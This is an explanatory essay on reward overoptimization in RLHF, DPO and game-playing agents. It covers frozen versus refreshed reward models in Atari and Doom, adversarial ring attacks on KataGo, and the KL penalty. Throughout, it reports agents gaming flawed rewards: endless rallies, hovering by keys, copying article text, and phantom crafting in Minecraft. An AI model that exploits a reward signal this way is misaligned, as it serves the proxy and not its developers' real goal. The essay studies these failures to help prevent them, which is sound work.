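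Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. So any policy implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy makes more likely than the reference policy does. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the labelers' choices. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, relative to the reference policy, the formula gives a 53% chance that a labeler would choose the first.

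Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO that use no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most of the largest models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

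Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than they are for any particular equation.

Smaller models did worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, and the implied rewards of small models depended more on length. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that the policies had other features to exploit. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This is an exception to the pattern, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

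Rafailov and colleagues say the decline occurs because the comparisons don't determine a single best policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference policy. One labeler prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with anything. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy makes the first two answers equally likely. A policy can do this by giving them 50% each, or by giving them 1% each and the third answer 98%. Both policies fit the data equally well, even if the third answer is nonsense.

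One experiment used a small artificial problem in which a network chose a sequence of actions and the data contained a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods tested moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data, and the sequence marked as preferred became less likely during training.

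## Whether being learned or being frozen makes a reward exploitable

A third view is that the difference between games and language models comes more from freezing the reward model than from learning it. In most experiments on overoptimization, researchers fit a reward model to comparisons, freeze it, and then train a policy against it. AlphaZero also relies on a learned network that is often wrong, but the results of real games keep correcting it. Christiano and colleagues came close to this view in 2017, when they concluded that human feedback needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

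### AlphaZero's value network

AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each move and a number $v$ between −1 and +1 that estimates the average final result from the current position. A network that predicts the outcome this way is called a value network.

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's search as favouring moves that it has tried less often, that have a high probability under the policy, and that lead to positions with a high $v$. AlphaZero then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. It is therefore more likely to play towards a position that $v$ overrates, much as training makes a chat model more likely to give an answer that the reward model overrates.

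Every finished game provides a check on these estimates. The rules give the result $z$, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the game's actual result and the predicted one. The second moves the policy's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the search's distribution over moves. The third keeps the parameters small, with a strength $c$ chosen by the developers. The game's result appears only in the first term, so wins and losses train the value network directly and the policy indirectly, through the search that depends on the value network.

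The adjusted network then plays the next games against itself. AlphaZero always uses the latest parameters, while its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with the best network so far and replaced it only when a new one won 55% of the games between them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the training data as a queue in which new games replace old ones. Training ran for 700,000 steps and compared predictions with real results for 4,096 positions at each step, or about 2.9 billion positions in total, counting repeats.

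Suppose the value network gives some position +0.9, but AlphaZero wins only 20% of its games from there and loses the rest. The mean result is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$, and the average squared error of an estimate $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(z - v)^2] = 0.64 + (v + 0.6)^2$$

If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and the agent wins 20% of games, the average squared error is 2.89 at the current estimate of 0.9 and lowest at −0.6, so training pushes the estimate down. Suppose each game moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. A loss takes it from 0.9 to 0.71 and a win takes it to 0.91, so the average after one game is 0.75.

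| Games played from the position | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | −0.08 |
| 20 | −0.42 |
| 50 | −0.59 |

Suppose another move leads to a position with a correct value of +0.3, from which AlphaZero wins 65% of its games. At first the search favors the bad position. After about five games, the estimate for that position drops below 0.3 and play shifts to the better move. A frozen reward model would keep giving the bad position 0.9, and the policy would choose it more and more often. The policy's measured reward would triple, from 0.3 to 0.9, while its win rate fell from 65% to 20%.

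In this example, the correction mostly stops once the estimate is just below 0.3, because the search then mostly explores other moves. The estimate may stay near 0.29 even if the true value is −0.6, which does no harm as long as a better move is available. Underrated positions are harder to correct, because AlphaZero seldom plays into them and gets few results that could raise the estimate. AlphaZero adds some random noise to its search so that it tries neglected moves, but self-play mostly corrects overestimates that lead AlphaZero to play into a position, so it doesn't make the value network accurate everywhere.

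These revisions can replace long-favoured strategies. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, during its 40 days of training, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that Go players had refined over centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of sequences that no human had known.

### Atari agents with frozen and updated reward models

Researchers can use Atari games to separate the effect of learning a reward from the effect of freezing it. They can hide the game's score from an agent, train it on a learned reward, and use the score to measure how well it plays.

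Christiano and colleagues usually collected new comparisons throughout training. With 3,300 of them, their agent for Pong, a simple tennis game, matched or came close to an agent trained on the real score. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots over and over.

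Christiano and colleagues attribute the endless rallies to the change in what the agent encounters as it improves, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. The earliest clips came from an untrained agent, so they presumably showed it losing many points and winning few. Human error can't explain the rallies, because a program with access to the score labelled the comparisons.

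In a cleaner test, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine Atari games, starting with recordings of an expert player. The reward model's only input was the screen, with the score blacked out, and it was trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips. In most runs, a program again labelled the comparisons using the true score. Training alternated between 100,000 steps of play with a fixed reward model and an update of that model, for 50 million steps in total.

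Ibarz and colleagues then took the finished reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the reward model had learned from all the comparisons before the new agent started training, the agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. As the agents trained in those three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score plummeted.

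These are the scores that the updated reward models produced in the three games, next to those of the expert and of a similar agent trained on the true score:

| Game | Expert's average | Reward model updated during training | True score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Ibarz and colleagues show the results of the frozen runs only in a bar chart, without giving an exact figure for the drop. Even the updated reward models were far from perfect, as the gap in Hero shows. The comparison between the last two columns is uneven because the reward models learned from labels on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

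The loopholes arose partly because each label compared whole clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, without indicating which moment in the better clip had earned the points. A reward model might therefore give an agent credit for walking up to a key as well as for taking it, and the agent could earn more by stepping back and forth in front of the key. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the same imprecision sometimes helped. Their simulated robots did slightly better with 1,400 comparisons than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

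If the reward model is still learning, the trick with the key doesn't last. Once the agent starts to hover in front of keys, the labeller sees clips of the hovering and prefers clips in which the agent takes the key. Ibarz and colleagues did see exploitation in runs where the reward model kept updating, especially when labels were noisy. Predicted reward rose as performance fell, but these drops were temporary. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

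This is the best evidence for the third view, because the same kind of reward model, trained on the same labels, was safe in one arrangement and exploitable in the other. The arrangements also differ because the new agent took its own route through the game, while the labels described an earlier agent's behaviour. A reward model that learns alongside a policy gets labels on that policy's mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of having more labels.

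However, freezing alone isn't enough to make a reward exploitable. The frozen reward models did no comparable damage in the other six games. The rules of chess are frozen too, and AlphaZero can't exploit them because they contain no errors about who won. Learning a reward from limited data introduces errors, and freezing it leaves those errors in place while the policy moves towards them.

### A learned simulator of Doom

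The same thing can happen when the reward is correct and the environment is learned. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded an agent acting at random in a level of the shooting game Doom where monsters throw fireballs. They trained a network on the recordings to predict what would happen next, then trained a new agent entirely inside the network's predictions. The agent's reward was the number of steps it survived.

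Some agents found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. When the network's predictions were nearly deterministic, an agent survived for about 2,100 steps in the learned simulator but only about 190 in the real game, no better than acting at random. Unlike the bugs in hand-written simulators, this flaw came from gaps in the training data, because a random player would seldom have moved the way the exploit required.

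Updating a learned model is one way to protect it from exploitation, but Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem without collecting new data. They made the simulator's predictions more random, so tricks that depended on one exact response stopped working reliably. At the best setting, the agent survived for about 920 steps in the simulator and 1,090 in the real game. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from.

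### Refreshing the reward model of a chat model

Developers of chat models can do what the Atari researchers did. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe iterated, or online, RLHF, in which they collected comparisons of the latest models' answers and retrained both the reward model and the policy about once a week.

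Gao and colleagues used their overoptimization law to estimate how much such rounds could help. As before, let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same law, each one adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right)$ to the gold reward, and the total is

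$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Refreshing the reward model therefore adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold reward. With four rounds, $d = 11$ and $\beta = 0.25$, this is $0.25 \times 11 \times \ln 4$, or about 3.8 standard deviations of gold reward. With $\alpha = 0.6$, as in the earlier example, a single round covering the same total distance would have lost almost all its gain and ended at 0.01. Four rounds end at 3.82, because each stops at a distance of 2.75, before its own peak, and adds about 0.95.

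The improvement the formula predicts is too large to take literally. With $k$ rounds, its best result is exactly $k$ times that of a single round, so a hundred rounds would give a hundred times the improvement. This follows from Gao and colleagues' explicit assumptions that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The first assumption is doubtful, since a policy that already writes good answers has less room to improve. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail for very short rounds and did not test it with repeated ones. The formula is more useful for its implication that refreshing doesn't reduce the loss that $\alpha$ captures, which they attribute to ordinary noise in the reward model.

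In a later experiment with repeated rounds, described in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert and gave each output a score and written comments. A copy of the model in training graded the outputs in the expert's place, and its grades served as the proxy reward.

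They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated that gain as the maximum and measured how much of it each kind of proxy could achieve:

| Proxy reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never refreshed | 8% | 39% |
| Refreshed by rewriting the grading instructions | Up to 35% | About 35% |
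| Refreshed by fine-tuning on the expert's full reviews | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

For the stories, the unrefreshed proxy produced a gain of about 3 points, and the best refreshed one produced all 39. The fine-tuned proxies also needed many fewer expert reviews than direct training, 3 to 20 times fewer for the stories.

Refreshing the grader is probably less effective than the table suggests. The proxy in the first row was not fine-tuned, so the difference between the first and last rows combines the effects of a better-trained grader and a more recent one. Giving the grader new instructions was also a way of refreshing it, but for the research plans this worked no better than leaving it unchanged. For the stories, nearly all the benefit of rewriting a shared set of grading criteria came from the first revision.

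Refreshing can fall short even with fine-tuning. Ye and Benton trained one proxy to predict only the expert's score, without the comments, which makes it their variant most like an ordinary reward model. Each refresh brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but within 200 steps the policy was overoptimizing against it again. A proxy trained on the same number of full reviews held up with 800 steps between refreshes. How often a reward model needs new data thus depends on how quickly the policy can find the model's errors.

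Timing also matters because the damage from overoptimization can be hard to reverse. Ye and Benton found this with their policies, so in the runs with rewritten instructions they used expert reviews to check for the first signs of decline. The Atari agents, by contrast, recovered from their temporary drops. The language-model evidence comes from only two tasks, with one or two runs per method and no human experts, so it is unclear whether language models generally recover less easily.

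### New labels are still judgements

With each refresh, a reward model learns what labellers think of the latest behaviour, whereas AlphaZero's value network learns from each game who won. If the labellers share a misconception, new comparisons will repeat it, as Karpathy argued about Go. Refreshing can therefore make the reward model match the labels without making the labels correct.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Ye and Benton could measure the second gap, because both used a model's scores to define success. Ibarz and colleagues measured it directly in their Atari work by repeating some of their runs with human labellers and comparing the results with the game score.

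The human labels were clearly worse than the program's in three of the nine games, even though the labellers kept judging new clips throughout training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes let the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

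The ball-dropping agent had found an exploit that new labels didn't remove. Labellers were told to judge only what they could see in each clip, and a 1.7-second clip that begins after the restart shows only a successful hit. Labellers also got between 5% and 10% of the comparisons wrong, which made little difference in most games but did real harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Human judgement was sometimes a better training signal than the score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever passes another car, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. Christiano and colleagues found that labellers rewarded any progress towards passing, and that an agent trained on their judgements scored higher than one trained on the score itself with the same kind of algorithm. But they could tell that these judgements helped, and Ibarz and colleagues could tell that other judgements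 did harm, only because both teams could check the results against the game's score. Developers of chat models usually have no such score.

### Adversarial policies against KataGo

If real game results correct AlphaZero's errors of judgement, a Go program with years of self-play should have few serious errors left. KataGo, an open-source program, trains much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other networks solely to beat it.

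Unlike in self-play, the adversary trains against a frozen copy of KataGo, and only the adversary learns. During its search, the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It has no access to KataGo's parameters, can change the board only by legal moves, and is rewarded for actually winning the game.

The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games and was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary.

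The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on powerful home computers, it lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

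KataGo's value network is central to the failure. In a typical loss, it estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

An error that large can survive billions of corrected predictions because self-play results, though true, come only from games between two copies of the same program. If KataGo's network rates a ring of stones as safe, the opponent's network does too, so the opponent has little reason to attack it. The ring survives, the result appears to confirm the estimate, and training has nothing to correct. In the earlier example, by contrast, the overrated position led to losses in 80% of games because the opponent knew how to win from there.

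Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also suspect self-play. They suggest that playing only one opponent, with the same strength and reasoning, discourages exploration. To test whether KataGo's type of neural network was the cause instead, they trained a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, to a professional level, and the ring attack beat it too.

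KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which supports the idea that ordinary self-play had rarely produced such positions. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the ring to win 47% of its games against an updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

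KataGo's developers continued their work, and Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks. One new adversary won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, with KataGo searching 512 positions per move. It used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. Another adversary used a bigger ring to win 56% of games against a network from May 2024, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

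Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained on. After the last round, the final adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 81% when KataGo searched 512. Nearly all of these attacks used rings that differed in size or in the stones inside them, differences that hardly matter to a human defender.

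The defences stopped old attacks, and new ones needed more compute when KataGo searched deeply. But nine rounds of attack and retraining fixed particular exploits without fixing the weakness behind them, even though every label was a real game result, free of human misjudgement. This is a warning about iterated RLHF, which also repeatedly optimizes against a frozen network, finds its errors and retrains it.

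KataGo faces a harder test than a reward model in training because it has to be right in any position an opponent can lead it to, while the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy is likely to write. If labels arrive quickly enough, developers can correct each exploit as the policy begins to use it. This protection only covers that policy during that training run. If developers reuse the finished reward model to train a different policy, they repeat the experiment that went wrong in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

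## What the KL penalty does in language models and in games

Refreshing a reward model requires new labels, but adding a KL penalty doesn't, because the penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place and makes them less rewarding for the policy to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason RLHF usually includes the penalty. Some developers of game agents also used it for other reasons, with rewards that came from the game itself.

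### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$. The policy $\pi$ has to maximize its average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

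$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

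The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. DPO starts from the same formula.

When one compares two answers $a$ and $b$, the sum $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

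Only the reward difference divided by $\beta$ matters here, so a value such as $\beta = 0.2$ means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### An exploit with a probability of one in a million

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain piece of nonsense once in a million answers, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything else. The formula gives these probabilities under the best policy:

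| $\beta$ | $e^{5/\beta}$ | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 268,000 | 21% |
| 0.36 | 1.08 million | 52% |
| 0.3 | 17.3 million | 95% |
| 0.2 | 72 billion | 99.999% |

With $\beta = 1$, the exploit is 148 times more common than before but still very rare. It becomes the most likely outcome once $\beta$ falls below about 0.36, and at 0.2 a normal answer appears about once in 72,000 tries. A developer who lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 would probably notice nothing wrong, but lowering it further to 0.3 would eliminate almost all the normal answers.

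A policy that always gives this answer has a divergence of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8 nats, so its penalty is $13.8\beta$ and its gain is 5. The two are equal at the threshold, $\beta = 5/13.8$, or 0.36.

Real penalties can be much weaker than that. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scaled their reward models so that scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's answers. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would mostly produce an exploit worth five standard deviations, even if the exploit's reference probability were only one in $10^{21}$.

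Policies trained with such a weak penalty often remain usable, partly because training stops well short of the best policy. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues knew the exact reward function, so they could estimate the best achievable reward by sampling answers from the reference policy and reweighting them. After 2 million training samples, their policies were still well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. PPO also learns only from answers that the policy produces. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would appear about twice in 2 million samples from an unchanged reference policy. Longer training removes some of this accidental protection.

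### Move 37 under a KL penalty

The same formula applies to good actions that the reference policy seldom takes. According to most accounts of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37. A Go program with a KL penalty could have a reference policy that imitates human players and gives the move that probability. For simplicity, this example treats the move as the whole episode and the average result of the game, between −1 and +1, as its reward.

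If the move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the average result rises by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the move becomes $e^2$, or about 7, times more likely, so the program plays it about once in 1,350 such positions. The move becomes the most likely choice only if $\beta$ is below about 0.02. With $\beta = 0.25$, even a move that turned a certain loss into a certain win would get a probability of only 23%.

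The formula uses only the reference probability and reward of each action, so it gives a brilliant move and an exploit of a bug the same probability if they match on both. Changing $\beta$ therefore can't suppress the exploit while still permitting the brilliant move.

Whether a KL penalty does more good than harm depends on how good unlikely actions usually are. Most text that a fluent language model would almost never write is bad, so penalizing improbable text removes far more bad answers than good ones. But a Go program that already plays better than any human can still improve through moves that humans would rarely play, so penalizing those moves could hold it back.

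### A guard against unfamiliar text

Ziegler and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In two of their tasks, where they trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books, the penalty also defined part of the goal. Labelers judged only how happy or how vividly descriptive the continuation was, and the penalty was supposed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

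In experiments without the KL penalty, the policy's reward came from a classifier that estimated how positive an Amazon review was. The policy wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With a bonus for randomness in place of the penalty, it wrote different gibberish, so encouraging randomness alone doesn't keep text readable.

A coding mistake showed that the KL penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward is wrong. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The policy was therefore still drawn towards natural language while it sought the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers describe the result as "not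 gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

The penalty is also weak against exploits that the reference policy already produces fairly often. In the news task, 10% of GPT-2's summaries began with the first three words of the article before reinforcement learning, and 78% did afterwards. The trained policy copied nearly all its sentences from the article. The increase from 10% to 78% alone adds about 1.25 nats of KL divergence, which at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a penalty of an eighth of a standard deviation of reward.

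Copying is only partly an exploit, because it made the summaries accurate in 29 of the 30 cases that Ziegler and colleagues checked. But labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles, and the researchers suspect that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it was quick. The copying continued despite the KL penalty and the fresh labels that the researchers collected throughout training.

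### Bayesian updating with the reference policy as prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that language models would need the penalty even if the reward captured human preferences exactly, contrary to what the guard explanation suggests. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or divides it among several that tie. This suits chess, where the aim is always to play the best move, but a model that writes stories shouldn't produce the same story every time, even if it is the best one.

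The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by a factor for how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results to give the posterior. Here the reference policy is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence factor. Korbak and colleagues argue that training with a KL penalty therefore approximately computes a posterior, and that the penalty makes the method work. In support, they cite a related method that also fits a language model to a target distribution and gets comparable results, but is not reinforcement learning.

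In the Bayesian interpretation, $\beta$ sets how heavily the update weighs the reward model's judgement. In the earlier example, the exploit leads by 5 points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model's predicted odds that a labeler would prefer it are 148 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the update uses exactly those odds. With $\beta = 0.2$, it raises them to the fifth power, as if five independent judgements of that strength agreed, even though there is only one judgement, from one network, and it is wrong.

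If the reward is flawed, Bayes' rule gives a flawed target distribution. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach it. Reward hacking is the first kind of failure, so a better training algorithm would make it worse by bringing the policy closer to the wrong target. They also acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues found at Anthropic.

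### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty steers a policy towards answers that the reward model scores accurately. If it does, a penalized policy should have a higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same distance from the reference. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, with penalties of different strengths.

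They found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and that the penalty made no measurable difference at a given distance. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, while without one the KL divergence kept growing, roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The penalized policies did reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance, which explains the wider gap between proxy and gold reward mentioned earlier.

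On the illustrative overoptimization curve from earlier, a policy at 9 nats would have a gold reward of 0.98 whether a penalty held it there or the developer stopped training there. The penalty is more convenient because the developer doesn't have to stop at the right moment. But choosing $\beta$ well, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing how far the policy can go before its answers get worse.

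Policies trained with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended up at quite different KL distances from the original model, so in some runs Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ automatically during training to hold the distance at 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. This limits the total distance but not how the policy uses it. Within 10 nats, a policy could give an exploit that the original model produces once in a million answers in about three quarters of its own.

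Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. Even their runs without a KL penalty were restrained, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which also slows its drift from the reference. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

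It is unclear whether the Bayesian result applies when a developer stops early instead of using a penalty. Gao and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in their setting. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also says that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping at a given KL distance, but it expresses doubt that the proof covers early stopping. Gao and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because two policies can have the same average gold reward at the same distance and still write different answers.

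The evidence supports a modest version of the guard explanation. Staying close to the reference policy protects against a faulty reward model, but in the one direct test, the KL penalty did this only by limiting how far the policy moved, not by moving it in a better direction.

### Human play as a reference in StarCraft and Minecraft

To help exploration and preserve a range of strategies, AlphaStar's developers penalized departures from a policy that imitated human players. The ratio formula shows how this can work. If two openings win equally often against a given opponent, the rewards cancel, and the best policy plays them in the same proportion as the human-trained reference. Without the penalty, an opening that wins 51% of games would replace one that wins 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards of +1 and −1, the ratio of the better opening to the other is only 22% higher than in the reference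 policy.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of removing the penalty in Minecraft. They first trained a policy to imitate about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing the game with a mouse and keyboard. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. The agent earned rewards for each item along the way, such as logs, planks and iron.

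Random exploration is impractical in this setting because collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks with probability 1/2 at each step would succeed once in $2^{60}$ attempts. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for random behaviour to help the agent find new rewards. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues replaced this bonus with a KL penalty towards the frozen imitation policy. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, the penalty encourages it to act like a human player.

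The experiments compared several starting points. The early-game policy in the table is the imitation policy trained further on videos of the first minutes of play.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward |
| Imitation policy | Yes | Progress as far as iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game policy | Yes | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Early-game policy | No | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

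Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 games and learned to obtain only the four items it could already get at the start. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues think it forgot its other skills. For example, the imitation policy has some latent ability to make a wooden pickaxe, but this earns no reward until the agent can reliably collect wood, and by then training has overwritten the skill. The comparison seems fair, since they tried five learning rates for the unpenalized agent and used the best.

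They also reduced the penalty during training, multiplying its coefficient by 0.9995 after each iteration, so it fell from 0.2 to about 0.03 over roughly 4,000 iterations. They wanted the agent to eventually maximize the reward, however different its behaviour had to become from human play. That makes sense only for developers who trust the reward, because a penalty meant to guard against a faulty reward model has to stay in place throughout training.

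AlphaZero had no KL penalty, and because it started from random play, it had no human skills to preserve. Staying close to human behaviour therefore does not explain the absence of reward hacking in chess and Go.

### Phantom crafting

The Minecraft agent, VPT, also found an exploit despite the penalty. Dharna and colleagues describe it in a paper co-written by Jeff Clune, who also worked on the VPT paper. Minecraft has a recipe book from which players choose items to make. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the ingredients appear in the crafting grid, the item can show up in the inventory without being made. The game doesn't record it as crafted, and the player can't use it. But the reward function was based on the inventory, so the agent still received a reward for the item.

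The agent learned to collect rewards for these phantom items. A phantom crafting table can't produce a wooden pickaxe, so an agent that relied on one couldn't reach the larger rewards that came later. The researchers suspected this was the main reason agents that started directly from the imitation policy failed to make progress.

This explanation doesn't fit the original paper very well. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues report that the agent reached iron ore and furnaces, which requires working pickaxes. They attribute its later failure to the imitation policy's low probability of smelting iron. Phantom crafting may have caused problems in other runs, or contributed to the failure in this one.

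Agents that started from the early-game policy didn't adopt the trick. The researchers hypothesize that this policy had learned from players who made the basic tools correctly, so it was more likely to do the same. Once an agent can make real tools and use them to mine ore, a phantom item gives it a quick reward but a lower total reward. Both sets of agents had the same KL penalty coefficient, so the difference came from the reference policy and the skills it supplied.

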